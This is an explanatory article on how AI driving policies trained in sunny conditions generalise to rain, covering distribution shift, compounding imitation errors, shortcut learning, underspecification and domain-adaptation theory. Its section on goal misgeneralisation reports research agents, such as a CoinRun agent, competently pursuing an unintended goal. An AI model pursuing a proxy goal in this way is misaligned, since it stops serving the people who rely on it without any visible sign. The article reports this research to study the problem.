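# Training in sunshine, acting in rain: how AI decision-making generalises to new environmental conditions

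## What changes when a system trained in sunshine meets rain

Machine-learning systems learn to act from examples collected in particular places, seasons and weather. Suppose the developers of a self-driving car recorded all their training drives on dry, sunny days. The first time it rains, the car may cope well, or it may brake too late or drift out of its lane. To predict which will happen, the developers need to know how well the car generalises, meaning how well its learned behaviour carries over to conditions that the training examples did not include.

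The car in this example learns by imitation, a common method. Its developers record an expert driver, pairing each observation, such as a camera image, with the action the expert took. Training then adjusts a neural network so that its outputs match the expert's actions as closely as possible, on average over the recording. For example, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) minimised the squared difference between the predicted and recorded steering angles in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. The learned rule that turns observations into actions is called a policy. When a single network turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands, engineers call this end-to-end driving.

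Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, built almost exactly this car in a simulator. Their baseline policies trained only on rural roads in summer, in dry weather and daylight, with cars as the only other traffic. Most of the policies took in one camera frame at a time and output a steering angle and a throttle setting.

### Inside and outside the training distribution

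A distribution describes how likely different inputs and situations are. On sunny drives, hard shadows are common, umbrellas are rare, and headlights reflected in standing water hardly ever appear. Another sunny drive will produce images that no camera has recorded before, but they come from the same distribution as the training data, so they are in-distribution. Images from a rainy drive come from a different distribution, so they are out-of-distribution (OOD).

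The change from sunshine to rain is a distribution shift. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formal definition, in which a shift occurs whenever P(x, y), the joint probability of an input x and its right answer y, differs between training and use. Training reduces the average error under the sunny probabilities and doesn't take the rainy ones into account.

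"Out-of-distribution" can mean anything from a light shower on a familiar road to a snowstorm in a strange city at night. Mallak and Maalouf therefore count how many factors differ from their training data. Rain on a rural summer road by day differs in one factor, and rain in a city at night differs in three. The count is a rough guide at best, since in their tests nightfall alone reduced the policies' performance far more than moderate rain did.

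### Four effects of rain

Rain sounds like one change. It is really four, and a fix for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The most obvious change is in how the scene looks. The sky darkens, shadows fade and the asphalt shines, but the road layout stays the same. *The Constant Eye* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits a driving scene into its appearance A and its geometry G, with P(A, G) = P(A | G) P(G). A pure appearance shift changes P(A | G), the way a given layout looks, but not P(G), the distribution of layouts. If the right path also stays the same, statisticians call this covariate shift, in which p(x) changes but p(y | x), the right answer for a given input, does not. This is the most hopeful case because one rule can be correct in both kinds of weather, even if training on sunny data alone has not found it. It is also hard to observe in isolation because, as Wang and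 colleagues point out, rainy recordings often come from different places than sunny ones, so a policy may fail on them because of an unfamiliar junction rather than the rain.

Rain also interferes with the sensors. Drops stick to the lens, and drops in the air scatter and absorb light. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, review tests in which artificial rain blurred camera images and altered the edges, brightness and contrast of objects. In lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, rain weakened the echoes from objects and added noise points where there was no object. The rain model in *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) removes more lidar points at greater distances and adds false returns close to the car. Rain affects radar less, though Xia and colleagues note that raindrops can still scatter and weaken its signal.

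Heavy rain can make a sensor lose information. In dry weather, an empty patch in a lidar scan of the road ahead nearly always means an empty road. In heavy rain, the same patch may mean a dark car whose reflected light never reached the sensor. The input is identical but the right answer is less certain, so p(y | x) has changed and covariate shift is the wrong description. A better policy can respond to the uncertainty by slowing down or using another sensor, but it cannot recover the lost measurement.

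Rain also changes the effects of the car's actions. Wet pavement reduces traction and manoeuvrability, according to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Rain and Flooding*. Control engineers write the physics as a function f, where next state = f(current state, action). Rain changes f, so the same pressure on the brake produces a longer stop. This change in f is a dynamics shift. A car that recognised every object perfectly in the rain could still hit one by braking where it would have braked on a dry road.

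Other people change their behaviour too. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?*, light rain lowers free-flow speed on American freeways by 2 to 13 percent, heavy rain lowers it by 6 to 17 percent, and the variance of speeds can fall by a quarter. The Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)*, the official British guidance, tells drivers in wet weather to take extra care around pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and horse riders. It also tells them to keep well back from the vehicle in front, so a following distance that was right in the sunny training data is too short in rain.

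How well a policy can handle this change in the right action depends on its input. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) reserves the term concept shift for cases where the inputs stay the same but the right answers differ. If a policy receives only the distance and speed of the car ahead, a given gap produces the same input on dry and wet roads, so no rule can get both right. If it receives a camera image that shows the wet road, the inputs differ, and a single rule could in principle cover both. However, the sunny recordings contain no example of the gap an expert keeps in the wet.

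On a real wet road, all of these changes happen at once. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes shifts in sensors, dynamics and the behaviour of others as entangled. A single score from a rainy drive will not separate their effects, and a test that alters only the image covers only the change in appearance.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

A driving policy's errors affect the images it receives next. If it steers slightly too far left, its next image comes from slightly too far left, where the expert may never have been. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong, which can take it further from anything in the recordings. By contrast, when an image classifier mislabels one photograph, the error doesn't affect which photograph it receives next.

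*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on how bad this can get. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations the expert met. If its mistakes did not affect the situations it met later, it would make Tε of them on average over T steps. But at each step it has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake, after which it may be in situations where nothing limits its error for up to T more steps. Multiplying the T steps, the chance ε and the T possible further mistakes gives a bound of T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, the expected number of mistakes rises from 0.1 to as many as 10.

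That is a worst case, and the ability to recover from mistakes makes a large difference. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm, DAgger, in which the policy does some of the driving, the expert supplies the right action for every situation the policy gets into, and the developers add those examples to the training data. If the expert could always recover from a slip with few further errors, the total extra error grows only in proportion to T. This is of limited use for a car without rainy data, since somebody would have to let it drive in the rain first.

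The worst case is worse still for continuous actions, such as steering angles and throttle settings. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physics damps out small disturbances. The problem goes away if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the normal path. Similarly, Codevilla and colleagues injected noise into a tenth of their training drives so that the data would contain examples of recovery.

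Errors compound on sunny days too, but rain can raise the error rate from the first step. Any position the car then drifts into is unfamiliar, and the rain makes the view from it unfamiliar as well.

In an open-loop test, researchers run the policy on recorded data and compare its outputs with what the expert did. Because the outputs don't affect what comes next, the test cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover, as the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions affect what happens next.

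Codevilla and colleagues trained a varied set of driving policies in the simulator CARLA and found that two policies with identical prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove. Part of the reason is that small steering errors that alternate between left and right make the car wobble, while errors of the same average size that all point left eventually take it off the road.

More recent systems show the same thing. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven of them and found no significant correlation between how far the planned path was from the expert's and the closed-loop driving score (ρ = −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with better driving). The system with the smallest error had the second-worst driving score. A newer open-loop score, which checks for collisions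 and progress along the route, predicted closed-loop driving much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. That is a small sample, and the two rankings still differed in places. For example, a very cautious system ranked third on the open-loop score but fifth in closed-loop driving, where it lost points for going too slowly. Such a penalty could easily mislead in a test about rain, when slowing down may be the right response.

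So closed-loop tests provide better evidence, but they are hard to run in real rain. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), safety concerns confine closed-loop evaluation to simulation, at least for research benchmarks. Xia and colleagues add that nobody can schedule a real downpour or repeat it at the same intensity. Researchers therefore mostly choose between recordings of real rain, in which the policy's actions have no consequences, and simulators, which model those consequences but use artificial rain. Test tracks with sprinklers are somewhere in between.

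### Generalising and adapting

Results also depend on how much the developers were allowed to know about the rain. In domain generalisation, the strictest setting, they may use no data from the new condition, so a car trained in sunshine has to drive in rain using only what it learned in the sun. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) defines the task as using one or several related domains to train a model that works on an unseen one.

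Domain adaptation is easier because the developers have some rainy data during training, typically images without the expert's actions. They might have someone drive a car on a wet day, keep only the camera footage, and use it to train the network to represent sunny and rainy scenes more similarly. Xiao and Snoek also describe a variant, source-free adaptation, in which the developers adjust the trained model on rainy data before use, without using the sunny recordings again.

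Test-time adaptation trains a system only on sunny data, then updates it while the car is driving in the rain. The system learns from the unlabelled images that come in, for example by changing its weights to make its predictions less uncertain. No human tells it the right action, so it can become more certain of a wrong one. It must also make its first decisions in the rain before it has adapted, so those decisions still depend on domain generalisation. Good results from a method that had a thousand rainy images to work with don't show that it would do well without them.

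### Failure without warning

Rain is dangerous for human drivers too. The Federal Highway Administration counts an average of about 574,000 crashes and 2,810 deaths a year in rain or mist in the United States from 2019 to 2023. But people generally notice that it is raining and, as the speed figures above show, slow down, while a learned policy may not do either.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues named robustness to distributional shift as one of five practical research problems concerning accidents in machine-learning systems. They worried in particular about bad decisions that are "silent and unpredictable". They cited experience with speech recognition, where a system trained on clean recordings does very badly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its mistakes. Safety checks can fail in the same way. If a car relies on a vision system trained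 only in sunshine to confirm that the road ahead is clear, rain can make that check fail at the same moment as the driving.

Amodei and colleagues wanted a system in new conditions to perform well often and to recognise when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or call for human help. A car with only the second ability may still avoid a crash in rain by slowing down or handing over control. Many automated vehicles also have an operational design domain, a stated set of conditions they are designed to drive in, which may exclude heavy rain.

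They were also wary of assuming covariate shift, which would mean that rain changes only the inputs. They called this assumption very strong and untestable. Developers could check it only if they had the right answers for rainy inputs, and then they would not need the assumption.

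## Theory: why success in sunshine does not guarantee success in rain

Training on sunny drives could select a rule that fails in the rain, even if the right action for every image stayed the same. A simple numerical example with two cues shows how.

### Shortcuts

Suppose a car has to decide from each camera image whether to brake, and braking is right in half of the images. In sunshine, obstacles cast shadows, so a dark patch on the road ahead usually means that the car should brake. A rule that uses only the road's brightness is right in 95% of sunny images. A rule that looks for the obstacle itself is right in only 90%, because some obstacles are small or half hidden. In rain, wet asphalt is dark everywhere, so the brightness rule always brakes and is right in 50% of images. Blur reduces the obstacle rule's accuracy slightly, to 85%.

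On sunny training images, the brightness rule has an error of 5% and the obstacle rule has an error of 10%. Minimising the sunny error therefore selects brightness, even though in rain it is wrong more than three times as often as the obstacle rule. Letting the car use both cues doesn't help. If their mistakes are unrelated, the cues disagree in 14% of sunny images, and brightness is right in about two thirds of those cases, so the best way to combine them in sunshine is to follow brightness every time.

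More sunny data would only make the estimates of the 5% and 10% error rates more precise. If instead a fraction r of the training images were rainy, the brightness rule would have an average error of 0.05 + 0.45r and the obstacle rule 0.10 + 0.05r, so the obstacle rule would have the lower error once r passed one eighth. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that follow verbal instructions, also argues that extra data reduces the problem only if it adds the variation that matters.

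Brightness is a shortcut in this example, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in other conditions. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) treats each observation as a combination of a causal feature u, such as an object's shape and position, and a shortcut feature v, such as the texture behind it. An ideal policy satisfies P(a | u, v) = P(a | u), which means that changing v while u stays fixed does not change the action a. A network can violate this condition even when u is the better predictor, because v may be easier to learn. So the car could still be unsafe if the sunny figures were reversed, with 95% for the obstacle and 90% for brightness.

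Real robots can also learn misleading cues from their training data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes an experiment in which a robot had to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. The demonstrations contained both motions equally often, but most of the horizontal ones had a white background. When tested against white, the robot succeeded only 44% of the time, often pulling horizontally and making the upper book fall. The researchers raised success to 84% by identifying the demonstrations responsible and rebalancing the data. They could do this because the failures had already happened and the data contained some counterexamples. Recordings made only in sunshine contain no rainy examples to give more weight to.

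### The tank detector

In a well-known story about shortcuts, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network sorts the training photographs perfectly and does equally well on photographs the researchers had held back, but on a fresh set it does no better than chance. The photographer had taken all the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and all the ones without tanks in sunshine, so the network had learned to tell overcast skies from clear ones.

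This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992 and finds no primary source for any of them. The details conflict. In some versions the tank photos are the sunny ones, in another the difference is the angle of the shadows in the morning and the afternoon, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky attributed the difference to two rolls of film that had developed differently. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did research on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s, but their accounts mention no such failure. A related study from the same project even describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness. The legend may have started with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference.

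Leask, Armstrong and Gorman later recreated the tank story deliberately in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*. They fine-tuned CLIP, a large pretrained image model, on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. The resulting classifier separated its training images perfectly. The separation disappeared on images where tanks and brightness were less closely linked, and in the sample they displayed, the end of the scale that should have held the tanks had more pictures without tanks than with them. The demonstration was small and designed to make the classifier fail, but it shows that a modern pretrained network can make this mistake.

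In the legend, the held-back photographs came from the same two days as the training photographs, so a network that classified them by the sky alone would pass the test. Similarly, a developer who sets aside a tenth of the sunny drives for testing will learn only how the car performs on other sunny drives.

### Equal scores, different models

In the braking example, the sunny score favours the wrong rule. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure, because the best possible score in training requires the shortcut. The paper cites a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink helped predict the diagnosis, but it would be missing if the classifier examined patients before the doctor did.

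Their main subject is underspecification, a different problem in which the sunny score cannot distinguish good rules from bad ones at all. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-back data from the training distribution. If the obstacle rule were also right in 95% of sunny images, a sound car and a dangerous one would have the same score, and something arbitrary would decide which one the developers got.

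To measure this, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier, a ResNet-50, fifty times on the same photographs. The runs differed only in the random seed, which sets things like the network's initial weights. On clean test photographs the fifty networks performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on clean photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the altered ones, so choosing the network that scored best on clean photographs would have been close to choosing at random.

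The spread between networks depended on the alteration. It was only 0.3 points for changes in brightness, and even for pixelation it was small next to the 56 points that the average network lost. Underspecification explains why two identically trained networks differ in a new condition, but most of the drop under pixelation was common to all fifty.

A medical test in the same paper is closer to a new sensor or a wet lens. The researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again varying only the random seed, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from training. Accuracy varied more between networks on the new camera than on the standard test. Two of the networks gave probabilities that matched the true frequencies of disease about equally well on the familiar cameras, but differed in how well they matched on the new one.

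A successful test in the rain is evidence only about the network that was tested. If a developer retrained it on the same sunny drives with a new random seed, the new network could score the same in sunshine but drive differently in rain.

### Competent behaviour with the wrong goal

A classifier that relies on a shortcut gives a wrong answer, but an agent that does so can skilfully carry out a long series of actions towards the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and training strengthens whatever leads to reward.

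In one of the games, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. The computer-generated training levels varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going right and getting the coin earned exactly the same reward. In the test levels, the coin was in a random reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the far right, generally ignoring the coin on the way.

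The agent could have been heading right, or heading for the wall that the coin used to stand beside. In test levels with an end wall that it could pass through, the agent kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. So two parts of one trained system had learned different substitutes for the goal, one tied to moving right and the other to the wall.

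The training levels already varied in layout, which did not prevent the failure, but putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of them greatly reduced it. That figure doesn't apply to every task. In a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, researchers placed the cheese in larger and larger regions of the top right corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. When an agent trained to reach a yellow line in another maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its training had settled whether colour or shape mattered.

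Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random. Their formal definition compares how likely it is that the agent is pursuing some reward with how likely it is that the agent is following a fixed rule without a goal, given its path through the environment. If pursuing a reward is more probable but the agent earns little of the intended reward, they classify the failure as goal misgeneralisation. The calculation worked in a tiny grid world, but they concede that it quickly becomes intractable in larger ones.

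*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning, so it can also apply to a car that learned by imitation. Its definition requires that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, but doesn't assume that the system represents a goal internally or wants anything. One example shows both kinds of failure in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed skilfully and scored worse than if it had done nothing, even though it could observe the penalties it was collecting.

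Rain could cause either failure in a car. Blurred images might make it steer erratically. Or the car might have learned to follow the vehicle in front instead of the route, because the two could produce much the same driving on sunny commuter roads. If the driver ahead then pulled onto the hard shoulder to wait out a downpour, the car would smoothly pull in behind, and a monitor for erratic steering would not detect the mistake.

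Later work on CoinRun shows how misleading a success rate can be. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of them, but a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%, because many coins lay in its path. The agent's score is therefore little evidence that it even half understood the task. Their method used unlabelled images from the new levels to form two hypotheses about the reward, and a person then chose between them. After that single choice and some further training on the new levels, the agent reached 71.7%. In terms of the rain problem, this is adaptation, because the agent had already seen the new conditions.

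*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead changes the training objective, which is usually average reward over all the training environments. If the coin is somewhere unusual in one level out of a hundred, an agent that ignores it there loses very little average reward, so training that is only approximately optimal may never correct the agent. The alternative is to minimise the worst regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's reward in an environment and the best achievable reward there. A rare type of level then matters as much as a common one. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can survive training that approximately maximises average reward, but not training that approximately minimises the worst regret. In grid-world experiments, training on randomly varied levels produced the failure. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, although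 they did not always find the policy that minimises the worst regret. The method still needs a simulator that can generate the cases that reveal the failure, so the car's simulator must be able to generate rain.

### A bound on the error in rain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a rule can do in a new condition. It applies to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to brake. For every rule h in the set of rules that training could have selected, and leaving aside the uncertainty from limited data,

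error in rain(h) ≤ error in sun(h) + D + λ.

The first term is the ordinary test error on sunny images. D measures the divergence between the two kinds of weather. Any two rules in the set disagree with each other at some rate in sunshine and at some rate in rain, and D is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of rules. Ben-David and colleagues write D as half of a quantity they call the HΔH-divergence. The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint rule, which is the single rule in the set with the smallest total of sunny error and rainy error.

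In rain, h can be wrong only where the best joint rule is wrong or where h disagrees with that rule. Their disagreement in rain exceeds their disagreement in sunshine by at most D. In sunshine, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

For the brightness and obstacle rules, the best joint rule is the obstacle rule, so λ = 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25. The two rules disagree in 14% of sunny images and 50% of rainy ones, so D = 0.36. The bound therefore limits rainy error to 0.05 + 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.66 for the brightness rule and 0.10 + 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.71 for the obstacle rule. The true rainy errors are 0.50 and 0.15, so both limits hold, but the brightness rule has the lower limit despite its higher error. Because D and λ are the same for every rule in the set, the bound ranks rules by sunny error alone, and the ranking will be wrong whenever sunny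 error is misleading.

The bound can be useful when the weather changes only slightly. With a sunny error of 2%, a divergence of 3% under thin cloud and a λ of 4%, it guarantees an error of at most 9%. But D can be large even when the change is harmless. Developers can estimate D without knowing any right answers, by training a classifier to tell sunny images from rainy ones. (Strictly, the classifier must pick out images on which two of the driving rules disagree, but this matters little if the set of rules is flexible.) A faint blue tint on every rainy image could let the classifier separate the two almost perfectly, even if the tint hid no pedestrians. If the classifier mislabels 1% of each, D is about 1 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.98. Adding a sunny error of 5% gives 1.03 even before λ is added, so the bound is uninformative, because no rule can be wrong more than 100% of the time.

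Limited data weakens the guarantee further, because the full theorem adds a term for sampling error, 4√((2V log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m). Here m is the number of images from each kind of weather, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and V, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the set of rules is. With V = 1,000, m = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 2.

The car may still succeed in rain when the bound is empty, but this argument cannot show that it will. Even when D is small, nobody can compute λ without knowing the right answers in rain.

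### What unlabelled rain cannot settle

A method that also studies unlabelled rainy images during training can still fail in rain. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) considers a learner with labelled examples from the old condition and unlabelled ones from the new. It proves that covariate shift does not guarantee success when combined with either a small divergence or a small λ. In each case, for any method and any amount of data, there is a set of right answers in the new condition for which the method has at least an even chance of being wrong at least half of the time.

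The argument uses two imaginary worlds with the same sunny images, the same right answers for them, and the same rainy images. In one world the right response to the rainy images is to brake, and in the other it is to drive on. A learner receives identical data in both worlds, so it cannot distinguish them. Every decision about a rainy image that is right in one world is wrong in the other, so the two error rates on rainy images add up to 100% and at least one is 50% or more.

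Covariate shift holds in both worlds. It requires only that an image have the same right answer in sunshine as in rain, so it holds automatically if no image occurs in both. Two camera images are practically never identical pixel for pixel, so for a car the assumption constrains very little on its own. The divergence can also be tiny. In one of the paper's constructions, the inputs are points on a line, with the old condition on the odd-numbered points and the new one on the even-numbered points. Each permitted rule can cut the line at only one place, so it can barely separate the two sets, yet their right answers are opposite.

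This worst-case result assumes that the learner has no labelled examples from the new condition and no other knowledge of how the two conditions are related. A few labelled rainy drives would distinguish the two worlds. So would the knowledge that a pedestrian in the road is a reason to brake in any weather, which the engineers have even if the training data doesn't show it. Under the bound, success in sunshine also carries over to rain if the divergence and λ are both small. Reweighting the sunny examples to resemble rainy ones, or searching for cues that mean the same thing in both conditions, adds an assumption about how the conditions are related.

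### How errors build up during a drive

The bound and the impossibility result both concern single decisions. Over a drive, errors compound, and in the worst case an imitator's total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by T²ε. Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived this quadratic growth in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. In the later version of the theorem by Ross and colleagues, the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, and ε is the imitator's average error rate along the expert's route.

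With 100 steps and a sunny error rate of 0.001, the limit is 10. If rain raises the error rate to 0.01, the limit rises to 100, which is the total for getting every step wrong, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

The worst case is when all the errors come at the start. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean a 10% chance of a mistake at the first step and no chance of one afterwards. If that mistake ruins the whole drive, the expected cost is 10% of 100, which is 10. If the errors are instead spread evenly over the route and there is no recovery after the first one, the expected cost is about half the limit in sunshine and just over a third of it in rain.

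| Expected extra cost over 100 steps | ε = 0.001 (sun) | ε = 0.01 (rain) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have no later effects (Tε) | 0.1 | 1 |
| One mistake adds at most 5 to the cost (5Tε) | 0.5 | 5 |
| Evenly spread errors, no recovery | 4.9 | 37 |
| Worst case (T²ε) | 10 | 100 |

The error rate ε for rain has to be measured on rainy images along the route an expert would drive in the rain, not in a sunny test. The theorem describes how errors grow as the car drifts off the expert's route, but not how the weather changes ε.

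DAgger counters the drift by training the policy on the situations its own mistakes lead to. If ε is the error rate in those situations, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The second row of the table uses u = 5. u is small when the expert can recover quickly, but it can be as large as T when a mistake is irreparable, and DAgger then loses its advantage.

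If this training took place in sunshine, rain may raise ε again. It may also raise u, because a car that needs longer to brake or straighten out has more time to hit something.

More recent theory gives a stronger guarantee for plain imitation under certain conditions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. The guarantee assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the network can represent the expert's policy exactly and uses the same weights at every step. For a given number of recorded drives, the limit on how much worse the policy performs than the expert then grows only in proportion to T. Without further assumptions, learning interactively from the expert cannot improve on this. The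 T²ε result still stands because it uses only a policy's average error rate, whereas the newer analysis also uses how the policy was trained. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the performance gap between the policy and the expert when rewards were put on a common scale.

Steering is a harder case. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that such guarantees suit discrete choices but fit continuous control badly, because they need the learner to match the expert's exact action with high probability. This is feasible when the learner decides whether to brake, but not when it chooses a steering angle, which can take any value in a range. For continuous actions, the exponential worst case of Simchowitz and colleagues remains, and changing the learning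 procedure alone does not remove it. The walking robot also had continuous actions and showed no such growth, so the worst case need not be typical.

These guarantees all assume that the policy drives in the same environment where the expert made the recordings. None of them limits the error rate on a wet road, however many sunny drives the developers collect.

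## Theory: assumptions that would make behaviour in unseen weather predictable

Unlabelled rainy images do not determine the right action on their own, so any guarantee about behaviour in rain needs an assumption about how rain and sunshine are related. Researchers have studied several such assumptions, all of which can fail in rain.

### Overlap: the training data contains some rain

Suppose the recordings are mostly sunny but include a few rainy drives. Let p_sun(x) be the probability of an image x in this mostly sunny collection, and p_rain(x) its probability on a rainy drive. The ratio w(x) = p_rain(x) / p_sun(x) is the image's importance weight. Under covariate shift,

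error in rain(h) = average over the training images of w(x) × error of h on x.

Multiplying by w(x) cancels p_sun(x) and leaves p_rain(x), which turns an average over sunny images into an average over rainy ones. Developers can then minimise the weighted error as if they had made all their recordings in rain. Muandet (2025) notes in *Imprecise Generalisation* that unlabelled images from the new condition are enough to estimate the weights. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to estimate the probability p that an input came from the new condition, then used p / (1 − p) as its weight.

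Weighting reduces the effective sample size, for which a common rule of thumb is (Σw)² / Σw², where the sums run over the training frames. Suppose 1% of 10,000 frames show rain, and no dry frame could have come from a rainy drive. The 100 rainy frames each get a weight of 1 / 0.01 = 100, and the 9,900 dry frames get 0. The weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to 1,000,000, so the effective sample size is 10,000² / 1,000,000 = 100. If the true error rate is 10%, an estimate from 100 independent frames has a standard error of 3 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for 10,000. Even 3 points is optimistic, because at ten frames a second, all 100 could come from ten seconds of the same shower.

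If the training data contains no rainy frames, p_sun(x) is zero for every rainy image and w(x) requires a division by zero. The dry frames still have a weight of 0, so the model has no frames to learn from. The formal condition, absolute continuity, is that anything that can occur in rain must also be able to occur in the training data.

A handful of examples technically satisfies the condition but may not help much. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), most datasets had only two examples of the rare group that contradicted a shortcut, and several correction methods worked poorly. Validation scores overestimated final test performance and sometimes pointed to the wrong settings, because a model could get two examples right by chance.

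Developers can check for overlap using the classifier that estimates the weights. If it separates the training images from the rainy ones almost perfectly, the two hardly overlap. Developers could increase the overlap by describing each scene only by the distance and speed of the car ahead, but the covariate shift assumption would then fail because that description leaves out the wet road. Overlap with light rain is also weak evidence of overlap with a cloudburst.

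### Invariance: some relation holds in every condition

A pedestrian in the road is a reason to brake in any weather, unlike a dark patch. If the training data covers several conditions, such as noon, dusk and overcast skies, a learning algorithm could search for relations that hold in all of them, on the assumption that they also hold in rain.

Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz turned this idea into a training objective in 2019, called invariant risk minimisation (IRM). The network has two parts, φ, which turns an image into features, and g, which turns the features into a decision. With R_e for the average error in condition e, the objective is

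minimise Σ_e R_e(g∘φ) over φ and g, such that g minimises R_e(g∘φ) in every condition e.

The constraint means that if developers kept the features and retrained only the decision part, g, on images from any one condition (dusk, noon or overcast), they could not improve on the g they already had.

*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) works through an example from the original work on invariant risk minimisation (IRM) that fits driving quite well. Let X₁ be how fast the gap ahead is closing, Y how hard the expert brakes, and X₂ how far the bonnet dips in the camera image, which is an effect of the braking. X₁ is random with variance e², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance e², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. Only e differs between conditions. The best linear prediction of Y from both inputs gives X₁ a coefficient of 1/(e² + 1) and X₂ a coefficient of e²/(e² + 1). These are 0.5 and 0.5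 when e = 1, but 0.2 and 0.8 when e = 2, so no single pair is best in both conditions. If X₁ is the only input, its best coefficient is 1 in every condition. IRM therefore uses X₁ and ignores X₂.

Using X₁ alone makes the predictions worse in training. When e = 2, the mean squared error is 4 with X₁ alone and 0.8 with both inputs. But if rain on the lens makes the dip harder to see and raises the last noise variance from 1 to 25, the error of the predictor with coefficients 0.2 and 0.8 rises to 16.2, while the error of the invariant predictor stays at 4.

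IRM needs several training conditions. With only one, its constraint adds nothing, so a developer who treats all sunny drives as one condition gets ordinary training. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many conditions are enough in a simple model where some features have a fixed relation to the right answer and d "environmental" features have a relation that varies between conditions. With linear models and unlimited data from each of E conditions, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if E is greater than d. Otherwise its solution relies on environmental features, and a predictor that uses only those features can even have a lower training error than the invariant one. If shadows, glare, road gloss, puddles and spray each counted as one environmental feature, a developer would need six suitably different conditions.

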